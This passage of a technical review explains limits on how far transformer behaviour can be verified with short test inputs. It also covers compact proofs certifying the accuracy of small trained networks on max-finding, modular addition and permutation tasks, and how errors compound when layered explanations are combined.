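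They also have a result for two-layer networks with unlimited precision, in which the length that must be checked grows with the size of the weights. Their assumptions about positions are essential. If a network could treat every position differently, checking up to any finite length would not be enough, because its behavior could change at the next position.

### No computable limit from depth two

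Yang and colleagues prove that without Chen and colleagues' restrictions, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP programs of depth 2. Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it doesn't.

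The first step is to break the equation into simple ones of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. A string represents a solution by the number of times each letter occurs, so three x's mean that x is 3. A program can check addition by comparing counts directly. Multiplication takes a trick. Strings for x × y = z have the form

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

without the spaces. There are two x's, three y's and six z's, so this string represents 2 × 3 = 6. The capital letters are markers that keep the blocks equal in size. At each "y", the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At each "Y", it checks that the z's and Z's are equal in number. A block with three z's would fail the first check, because there are only two x's. The program also checks that the letters come in the right order.

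To combine the simple equations, the program reads a string with one section per equation and a separator between sections. It requires each variable to have the same count across sections. A program of depth 2 can do all of this.

This program is equivalent to one that rejects everything exactly when the equation has no solution. If someone could compute a sufficient length for programs of this size, they could find out whether the equation has a solution by running both programs on every string up to that length. Matiyasevich's theorem rules this out, so the sufficient length must grow faster with program size than any computable function. Because of the match between C-RASP and transformers, this also applies to two-layer transformers that compute the averages in attention exactly.

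This is consistent with the earlier results. Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs have no constant terms such as the "4" in "at most four ahead", and Yang and colleagues prove that such programs can't recognize brackets of limited depth. Izzo and colleagues assume that a small change in a layer's input changes its output only slightly. Testing whether two counts are exactly equal seems to require a sudden jump in the output, so their transformers probably can't run the programs in the proof.

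### Rounding brings back a limit

Real computers also round inside attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly over more and more tokens, each token's weight shrinks until it rounds to zero, so the head can count only up to a threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that transformers of this kind have a computable sufficient length that is exponential in a polynomial of the number of bits, the width and the number of layers.

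They also show that lengths of this order are sometimes necessary. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognize strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, it agrees with a transformer that rejects everything on all strings of fewer than 65,536 letters. (The quadratic limit for one-layer programs looks much smaller only because Chen and colleagues measure the constants by their size, while Yang and colleagues count the bits needed to write them down.)

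Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give explicit formulas for transformers that round everywhere and have no position encodings. A transformer of this kind stores information about each token as it arrives and never removes any. Henry and colleagues use this to build a machine that reads a string and detects whether two transformers have disagreed on it. The machine can never return to a state that it has left, like the ten-state machine that counts a's. If it can reach disagreement at all, it can do so within the length of its longest chain of states, so the formulas are upper limits on that length. One of them is the binomial coefficient

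(rL + s choose s),

where L is the number of layers, s is the size of the vocabulary, and r is a constant that depends on the number format. With two tokens, this is (rL + 1)(rL + 2)/2, which grows only with the square of the number of layers. With 12 layers and 50,000 tokens, it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ even if r is 1. The other formula gives more than 10¹⁵⁶ for 8-bit numbers and attention heads with 64 dimensions. The true length may be much smaller, but Henry and colleagues prove that any general limit must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and the number of values that the format allows.

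They also cover two transformers that agree on most strings instead of all. If the transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of sufficiently long test strings, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings at every greater length. The test strings must be longer than in the exact version by a factor of at least the vocabulary size.

This result matters for random testing because longer test strings can be far more useful than additional short ones. A random string of nine letters has a 1 in 512 chance of exposing the ten-state machine that counts a's. A random string of 18 letters has a 59% chance, which is the probability that at least nine of its letters are a's.

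That gain depends on the machine never losing its progress. If the machine instead looked for nine a's in a row and went back to the start at every "b", a random string of 18 letters would expose it only about 1% of the time. The long carries that made Price and colleagues' adders fail were rare in random sums for much the same reason, since a carry usually stops within a few digits.

### What this means for one trained model

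These theorems concern the worst pair of functions in a class, and a particular network may be much easier to check. No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair, but a researcher only needs to decide it for one pair. For example, "#a > #b" and "2 × #a > length" are both programs for the majority language on strings of a's and b's. We can prove that they are equivalent at every length without running them, because the length is #a + #b. A researcher can also often prove a program correct by induction. If a running count is right after n tokens, and the rule for the next token updates it correctly, then the count is right after n + 1 tokens.

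A proof about the program must also hold for the network. Friedman and colleagues' networks convert exactly into code, so a proof by induction about the code also holds for the network. Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs could disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs, and a proof by induction about such a program would not establish what the network does on those inputs.

Real transformers also have a finite context window, which limits the length of their inputs. An exact check is therefore possible in principle, because there are finitely many inputs. But a window of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁸¹² inputs of full length alone, so checking every input is still infeasible.

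A finite window can even make short checks less informative. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so a check on inputs of 100 tokens never uses the vectors for later positions. Nothing in the design forces the network to treat position 900 like position 100. Izzo and colleagues assume that position vectors repeat, which excludes networks like GPT-2.

The main difficulty in applying the theorems is choosing the class. A fixed-precision transformer without position encodings belongs to Henry and colleagues' class by design, but the sufficient length for that class is enormous. The sufficient length for small counting programs is short enough to test, but somebody has to prove that the network behaves like one of them at every length, which is most of what the check was supposed to establish. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem because the reset guarantees the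 structure their proof needs, whatever the network learns.

Trained transformers often work on inputs longer than those they saw in training, but only up to a point. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on lengths up to 50 still worked at 150, and others in which networks generalized from length 40 to 500, but performance always declined eventually. They also describe a 2021 study of addition in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit numbers, couldn't add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain point more training data made little difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that training may need impractically long inputs to single out a solution that works at every length. Their theorem is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it, since these networks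 may have failed for other reasons, such as how gradient descent happened to set their weights.

### Whether one mechanism serves all lengths

When there is no usable limit, researchers tend to rely on the weaker argument that a model will handle long inputs correctly because it uses the same mechanism for them as for short ones. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested whether a language model uses the same mechanism at different lengths.

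The model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and the task was adding two numbers of one to eight digits each. This gives 64 subtasks, such as adding a three-digit number to a seven-digit one. For each subtask, Sun estimated how much ablating each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections, one at a time, would change its predictions. The result is a "soft circuit", a list of scores for all the connections instead of a selection of which ones to keep. Sun then ranked the connections by score and measured how similar the rankings were between subtasks, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

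With a threshold of 0.6 for counting two soft circuits as equivalent, the 64 subtasks fell into about five clusters:

- both numbers have the same number of digits;
- their lengths differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one cluster, which suggests that some components matter for addition in general. As the threshold approached 1, each subtask ended up in its own cluster. Whether the model uses one circuit for addition therefore depends on how similar two circuits have to be to count as the same. Sun argues that the clusters are real because most appear within a narrow range of thresholds, and because a separate, threshold-free method of mapping the circuits gives similar groups.

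Sun also measured accuracy on 1,000 problems for each subtask. The model did better when the longer number came first, and in some cases swapping the two numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20%. A model that treated a + b and b + a as the same problem would be equally accurate on both. The two orders also fell into different clusters, so they differed in their circuits as well as in accuracy. A tester who checked only sums with the longer number first would have overestimated the model's accuracy, even on numbers of no more than eight digits.

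This is a correlation, and the soft circuits may not reliably show which algorithm the model uses. Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits can carry out the same procedure. The correlation also covers all 79,000 connections, many of which probably have almost no effect on the answer, so their ranking could be largely noise. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the model has switched algorithms. Components can also remain important while doing something different, so the correlation could be high even if the algorithm has changed.

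A second experiment makes the measure harder to interpret. Sun gave phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, logical expressions made up of "True", "False" and words such as "not" and "and". Parentheses never affect the answer in expressions with only "not", but adding them changed the soft circuits and lowered accuracy by 40%. Sun takes this as a sign that the model had not learned the rule. In expressions that also contain "and", where parentheses can change the answer, the circuits differed too, but accuracy held up, and Sun regards the difference as appropriate. A researcher therefore has to know in advance what the correct algorithm requires to judge whether a change of circuit is a bad sign.

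Sharing a circuit didn't guarantee correct answers on longer numbers. Among subtasks where both numbers have the same number of digits, whose circuits Sun counts as equivalent, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. An exponential curve fits the decline very closely, as one would expect if the model made a small error at each digit and the errors compounded. The decline is clear, but the fit is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only eight points.

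## Using the mechanism to prove accuracy without trying every input

Sun's soft circuits gave only indirect evidence about untried inputs. Researchers who know a mechanism in detail can sometimes prove that one input stands in for thousands of others. They can then run only the stand-ins and still guarantee a minimum accuracy over the whole domain. This is called a compact proof, and it takes much less computation than checking every input. Gross and colleagues developed the method on their maximum-finding transformers, which read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

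### How the transformer finds the largest number

Each of these networks has one layer with one attention head and no MLP or layer normalization. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the domain. The networks' average accuracy over the whole domain was 99.92%.

Three paths contribute to the network's answer at the last position:

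- The attention path gives each token a score, which determines how much the head reads from it.
- The copying path determines what a token adds to the logits when the head reads it.
- The direct path carries the last token straight to the output, bypassing the head.

Multiplying out the matrices along a path gives a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. In the attention table, the score depends almost entirely on the token being read and rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in that token. The head exponentiates scores to get attention weights, so it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below. In the copying table, reading a number raises that number's logit above the others by about 21.7 on average. The direct path and the positions of the tokens have much smaller effects.

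The hardest sequences are those with several numbers just below the maximum. On 41, 40, 40, 40, the head gives 41 about 53% of its attention and the three 40s share the other 47%. With the average figures above, 41 leads 40 by only about 1.5. If the other three numbers were all 30, almost all the attention would go to 41, and its lead would be nearly 21.7. Entries in the direct path's table are about 2.5 in size, so the direct path could reverse the lead of 1.5 but not the lead of 21.7.

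The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, where a number's own logit doesn't always rise the most. This hardly affects accuracy, since only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of these numbers.

### What counts as a proof

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower limit on that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the cost of running the program. If the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, the limit may be uselessly low, but it will still be true. (The argument treats the weights as exact real numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to later work.)

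The simplest program runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and returns the exact accuracy. With less computation, one can run the network on some of the sequences and count the rest as wrong. Running half the sequences can then prove a lower bound on accuracy of at most 50%. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross described this as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network. A proof based on the mechanism should give a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

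### Three distinct numbers are enough

The next proof checks only what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number, and one other number below the maximum. They prove that if a network of this type gives the right answer for every pure sequence that can stand in for a given sequence, it also gives the right answer for that sequence.

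The reason is easiest to see if we ignore the order of the tokens. Fix the maximum, the last number and one particular wrong answer. Let wᵢ be the exponentiated attention score of token i, let aᵢ be the advantage that reading this token gives the wrong answer over the right one, and let d be the advantage that the direct path gives the wrong answer. The wrong answer loses if

(Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ) / (Σᵢ wᵢ) + d < 0.

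The weights are positive, so this is the same as

Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ + d) < 0.

The second version is a plain sum with one term for each token. The maximum and the last number contribute fixed terms. Among the remaining tokens, one has the largest term, and replacing the others with copies of that token can only increase the sum. If the wrong answer still scores below the correct one after the replacement, it must also score lower on the original sequence.

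In the sequence 10, 50, 30, 20, the maximum is 50, the last number is 20, and the remaining numbers are 10 and 30. If the network is right on 10, 50, 10, 20 and on 30, 50, 30, 20, it must be right on the original sequence.

There are only 87,360 ways to choose a maximum, a last number and a smaller third number. For each combination, the proof assumes the least favorable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and certifies an average accuracy of 95.31%. The exhaustive method could run the network on just four sequences with that many operations.

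This check uses a small set of inputs but does cover the rest. Like the checks on short inputs in the previous section, it relies on a theorem about a whole class of networks, in this case every one-layer, attention-only transformer, whatever it has learned. Gross and colleagues' findings about these particular networks matter mainly for the treatment of order. If a network had relied on order, assuming the worst arrangement would have made the bound useless.

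The proof leaves 4.69% of the domain uncertified, or about 790,000 sequences. In the exhaustive check, an average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. So the network gets most of the uncertified sequences right, but the proof can't cover them because one of their stand-ins fails or might fail in some other order.

The method also works on longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied it to networks trained to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and it certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. An exhaustive check for 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. They trained separate networks for each length, so these results show that the proof can be reused but don't show that any one network works at several lengths.

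The program bounds the accuracy on each group of sequences before combining the results. A user who expects some kinds of input more often than others can therefore change the weight of each group without writing a new proof, though the bound may get worse.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even the cubic proof would consider about 10¹⁴ combinations. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for sub-cubic proofs, which never consider the maximum, the last number and the third number all at once. These proofs depend much more on what the networks have learned.

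The proof first uses the steep rise in attention. If the other numbers are far enough below the maximum, the head barely attends to them, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume the most harmful copying behavior in that group. It counts sequences in which another number is too close to the maximum as wrong. This can substantially lower the accuracy it proves, because about 6% of all sequences contain the number just below their maximum, and about 28% contain a number within five of it.

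The proof also adds up the worst cases of different paths, even when they can't occur together. Suppose one quantity is 0 for one maximum and 10 for another, while a second quantity is within 1 of 10 for the first maximum and within 1 of 0 for the other. Their total is always at least 9, but adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, because those minimums occur for different maximums.

Gross and colleagues avoid this with what they call the mean+diff trick. They move the average of the second quantity into the first, which makes the first quantity 10 for both maximums. They then have only the variation of 1 left to minimize separately, so the limit is again 9.

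Other versions of the proof replace a table with a simpler approximation. The attention table is nearly "rank one", meaning that multiplying one column of 64 numbers by one row of 64 numbers almost reproduces all 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a table into such pieces in order of size, and here the first piece is about 600 times larger than the second. The proof keeps the first piece and bounds the error from leaving out the rest.

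A second trick makes that limit tighter. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which one is highest, so the proof only needs to limit the differences between entries in the same row, not the sizes of the entries themselves.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
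| Simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention table, SVD only | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Simplified direct path, SVD only | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The lowest figure corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, which is too few to be a useful guarantee. The row above gives a useful one for the same network, with the same simplified picture of its direct path. The two rows differ only in how the leftover error is bounded.

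Simplifying the tables didn't reduce the number of operations the proofs needed at this size. The program still has to multiply out the whole copying table, and Gross and colleagues found no shorter way to handle it. They suspect this is partly because they don't fully understand how the copying works. They also tried approximating each matrix behind the attention table separately, but the possible errors compounded and the bound became trivial, a problem covered in the next section.

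### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

Gross and colleagues describe all these shortcuts as pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of a network with the values that do the most harm. When they used ordinary ablation to set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This suggests that position doesn't matter, but it still could on some sequences. With pessimal ablation, if the network still gives the right answer when position has its most harmful possible effect, the actual effect of position can't make that answer wrong.

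The drawback is that the most harmful values may not be able to occur in the same input. For example, a proof may combine the direct path from one last token with the attention scores from another, although a real sequence has only one last token.

They also measure how much of a network's behavior a proof leaves unexplained. This measure, called unexplained dimensionality, is the count of numbers someone would still have to look up if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were exactly right. The exhaustive proof treats the whole network as a black box, so it needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the 12,800 entries (about 2¹⁴) in the three large tables and two small ones for position. The sub-cubic proofs need between 2¹² and 2¹³ numbers.

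Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained, which is consistent with the idea that shortening a proof takes understanding. But this count doesn't measure how well the explanation matches the model. Both proofs with a simplified direct path leave about 2¹³ numbers unexplained, yet one certifies 63.3% accuracy and the other almost none.

The bounds also give evidence of how well the explanation fits each network. When Gross and colleagues applied the same type of proof to different networks, those with attention tables closer to rank one tended to get tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in bounds between networks. Across different types of proof, however, those that explain more usually certify lower accuracy, because each further simplification of a network leaves something out.

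### Clocks, pizzas and rectangles

The maximum-finding networks have no MLP, but most networks do. To extend the method, researchers turned to modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Several groups had already described networks trained on this task, but their descriptions didn't agree.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues found that their network placed the numbers on circles and added the angles. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues named this the "clock" algorithm and described another, the "pizza" algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling that angle gives 14, which is the same position as 2.

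The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm doesn't. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the center of the clock, which has no direction. Networks get around this by using several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually not opposite on the others. For a circle with speed k, the pizza algorithm gives a candidate answer c a score proportional to

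|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The first factor falls to zero when a and b are opposite, and the second factor is largest when c is the right answer. The clock algorithm's score has only the second factor.

According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), Nanda's and Zhong's groups identified the MLP's inputs and outputs but didn't explain how the layer computed one from the other. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubled the angles. Gromov had proposed a formula for a simpler kind of MLP, but Yip and colleagues don't think there was enough evidence that trained networks follow it.

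Yip and colleagues studied pizza-type networks that add modulo 59 and have 512 neurons in the MLP. They found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, at its own angle φ, and the full area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. The weights support this account, since the neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly and the angle in a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights.

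This account gives an error bound that doesn't depend on the numbers being added. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and on where the neuron's angle falls. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons and covers all values of a, b and c.

For the four main speeds in one network, the error bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues explain that the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so the errors partly cancel. They know of no efficient way to calculate how much, so they leave the cancellation out of their bound.

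When the analysis was repeated on 150 more networks, the median bound was 40% among the cases where the actual errors were small, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These bounds limit how far the neurons can be from the integral, so they don't directly certify how many sums the network gets right. That can be checked by running all 59² = 3,481 pairs, so the proof is useful here as a test of the explanation.

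Yip and colleagues also explained why the main network's outputs fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the network had been labelled "pizza". They traced this to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main speed. This signal helps the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weak.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out a single, more general algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron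 responds to a group of candidate answers that includes the right one. Neurons with different speeds pick out different groups, and the right answer is the only one in every group.

This pattern appeared in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and the number of speeds grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. But the theory assumes idealized neurons and randomly chosen speeds, so it doesn't certify the accuracy of any particular trained network. It also doesn't invalidate the distinction between clocks and pizzas. Bounding a network's error still requires knowing how its neurons carry out the general algorithm.

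### Three explanations of one network

Modular addition is a simple example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set that can always be undone. Another is applying two reorderings of five objects in sequence. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so a network that predicts the combined result of two reorderings has 14,400 possible inputs.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained on this task represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron treats certain families of reorderings alike, such as the 24 that move a given object to a given place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried to turn these two explanations into compact proofs and then developed a third explanation.

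The explanation is easier to picture with four objects. Each reordering of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves its corners in the same way. For five objects, the equivalent shape has five corners and is four-dimensional. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron corresponds to a pair of these corners, and that a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 5 × 5 pairs.

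The symmetry of this arrangement saves most of the work. In a network that followed the explanation exactly, changing the inputs would only rearrange the outputs, so the right answer would win by the same margin on every input. The proof works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. Run the idealized version once to find its margin.
3. Use the weights to limit how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealized ones on each input.
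4. Certify every input on which the margin is larger than this limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using the new explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The explanation based on families of reorderings gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. The one based on matrices didn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from it either.

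The bounds from the new explanation were mostly close to 100% or 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of corners, and others didn't treat all the pairs in the same way. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without these flaws and 50.4% for all 100, which implies that the bounds for the 45 flawed networks averaged close to 0%. In this case, a poor bound was a sign that the researchers had not understood the network.

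The usual interventions had not revealed the gap. Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by changing the networks' internal activity, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues tried the same interventions on a network that could not fit that explanation, and the results still seemed to support it.

The new explanation also accounts for a pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed and that the proof doesn't cover: networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the reorderings much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons because it has a shape with five corners. The other needs at least 100 because its smallest shape has ten corners.

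### Proofs that nobody has to write by hand

In all these cases, researchers studied one task closely and wrote a proof for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a more automatic approach.

One approach starts from a crosscoder, a separately trained tool that describes the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of features from one shared list. Once researchers have a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof of a network's accuracy, they can apply it to any network that has a crosscoder.

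The proof first calculates how well the network would perform if the crosscoder's description were exact, then bounds how far the real network can depart from this ideal case. To save computation, it treats features one at a time, so the bound must allow for any effect that several features have together inside a neuron. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Retraining the crosscoder with a penalty on such interactions raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the model's activity almost as accurately.

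The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but not yet for the whole model. A more basic limitation is that the proof covers only inputs the network has already been run on. Gross explained to Filan that the proof contains the crosscoder's encoding of every item in the dataset, and producing those encodings requires running the network on every item. Checking the proof is still faster than the original computation.

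Two other recent methods work on parts of larger models but, unlike the proofs for the toy networks, don't give a minimum accuracy for a whole task. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines two attention heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names. On 60 sentences, it tests whether each head's attention provably stays on the same target when the input changes slightly. At the smallest change reported, one head passed on every sentence and the other on 1.7% of them. When the change was four times as large, both failed. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a method for proving that a more readable substitute for an MLP layer stays within a set distance of the original for every input in a given range.

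### What a tight or loose bound is evidence for

Gross told Filan that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning nobody can do it without understanding the network. The toy-network results support this well. A false explanation can't produce a high bound, and without any explanation, the compute used by the cubic proof would be enough to check only four sequences. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which uses standards from the philosophy of science to compare methods of judging explanations, calls compact proofs a gold standard but adds that nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models.

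But a proof may rely on understanding the architecture rather than what the network has learned. Most of the cubic proof's reduction in computation comes from a theorem about attention, and it certifies 95% without using the fact that the attention table is nearly rank one. Someone could apply the proof successfully without knowing that these networks attend more to larger numbers.

A short proof may also be unreadable. Its length includes the time needed to check it, but not the time needed to find it. Gross sees this as an advantage, because researchers could ask a powerful AI system to search for explanations and grade the results by their proofs, which are hard to fake. Such a search might return a valid proof that no person can follow. That proof would establish the network's accuracy and show that the network has some regularity that makes a shortcut possible, but people might still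 be unable to describe the algorithm.

Wu and colleagues consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound only weak evidence against it. They could not certify any accuracy using the coset explanation, which is based on families of reorderings, even though every network they examined showed the pattern it describes. They also acknowledge that some worst-case assumptions in their proof may have been harsher than necessary.

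The maximum-finding networks provide the clearest evidence for this view. Leaving out the mean+diff trick halved the certified accuracy without changing the explanation, so the lower figure is not evidence against it. Yip and colleagues' integral is a similar case, since the neurons matched it to within 5% but the proof could only guarantee 70% or better.

Gross and colleagues would describe these cases differently, because they argue that difficulty in proving things about a network is difficulty in understanding it. Yip and colleagues likewise attribute their loose bound to an incomplete understanding of the integration. The disagreement is partly about how much an explanation has to include. The integral is a good explanation of the MLP if an explanation only has to identify the algorithm. If it also has to show why the small deviations from the algorithm do no harm, the explanation is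 unfinished, because nobody has shown with little computation why the errors of the rectangles cancel.

Researchers can often tell whether the explanation is wrong or the bounding method is poor by also measuring the actual error. Yip and colleagues ran every input and found that the error was far below their bound, which suggested that the bounding method was the problem. Wu and colleagues instead examined the networks with poor bounds and found missing neurons, which suggested that the explanation was wrong. When there are too many inputs to run, researchers can only estimate the actual error from a sample.

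## How errors build up when operations are stacked in layers

The maximum-finding transformers have one layer, while GPT-2 small has twelve. Researchers usually describe a deeper network one step at a time, so they need to know when correct descriptions of the steps combine into a correct description of the whole. With just two layers, there is already no general limit on how long test inputs must be. Even on inputs of a fixed size, errors can build up because each step works on the output of the previous one.

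### When correct steps make a correct whole

Suppose an algorithm first adds two digits and then splits the sum into tens and units. The sum is at most 18, so if researchers have checked the first step on all 100 pairs of digits and the second on every number from 0 to 18, they know the two steps work together. But in a longer addition, a column may also receive a carry, and 9 + 9 + 1 is 19. The second step could get 19 wrong, and neither check would reveal it.

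Exact descriptions therefore combine safely if every output of one step is among the inputs on which researchers checked the next step. Cai and colleagues' proof for recursive programs relies on this condition, which holds because every step of a long problem also occurs in the short problems they ran.

In a trained network, the second step receives a pattern of activity instead of the number 18. Many patterns may stand for 18 under the alignment map, and the second step could treat some of them differently. So a check of the second step has to cover every pattern the first step can produce, not just one per number.

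### Four axioms

Descriptions of trained networks are usually only approximate. For such descriptions, Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and translate between them in both directions. An abstraction map, α, turns the network's activity after a step into the algorithm's symbols, and a concretization map, γ, turns symbols into activity that researchers can insert into the network.

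Here zᵢ is the network's activity after step i, hᵢ is step i of the algorithm, and sᵢ is the algorithm's state after it has run steps 1 to i by itself. Each axiom must hold at every step for all but a fraction e of inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

| Axiom | Requirement at step i |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(zᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(zᵢ) = sᵢ |
| Component replaceability | The network's final answer stays the same if γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁))) replaces zᵢ |
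| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer stays the same if γᵢ(sᵢ) replaces zᵢ |

The equivalence axioms compare internal states, while the replaceability axioms compare final answers. The component versions start each step from the network's own activity, so they measure the error of that step alone, called component error. The prefix versions run the algorithm from the beginning, so they measure the error built up over all the steps so far, called prefix error.

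Suppose the algorithm keeps a running total and the input begins 2, 5. After the first step, the network's activity translates to 3 instead of 2. The network then adds 5 and reaches 8. Component equivalence holds at the second step because 3 + 5 = 8, but prefix equivalence fails because the algorithm's total is 7.

### Twenty steps at 5%

Component errors put an upper limit on prefix error. Take an input on which each of the first k steps passes its component check. The network and the algorithm start from the same input, so they agree after the first step. The second step starts from that shared state and passes its own check, so they agree again, and so on up to step k. The prefix can therefore fail only on inputs where at least one component check fails. If each check fails on at most a share e of the inputs, then

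prefix error after k steps ≤ e + e + … + e = k × e.

The union bound limits an algorithm's total error rate to the sum of the error rates of its steps. If each step has an error rate of 1%, an algorithm with twenty steps can differ from the network on at most 20% of inputs. At 5% per step, the limit is 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The error reaches this limit only if the steps fail on different inputs and no later step corrects an earlier mistake. If twenty steps each failed independently on 5% of inputs and nothing corrected the failures, all twenty would succeed on 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of inputs. If they all failed on the same inputs, they would all succeed on 95%. Each component's error is the same in all these cases, so researchers need a prefix check to tell them apart.

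The prefix check also needs less data. To guarantee a prefix error below 5% with the union bound, researchers would have to show that each of the twenty steps fails on at most 0.25% of inputs. At 95% confidence, that takes about 1,200 random inputs without a failure for each step, and more if all twenty limits must hold at once. If they instead run the algorithm from the start and check only its state after step 20, they need 59 random inputs without a failure.

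### Why replacements are harder to guarantee

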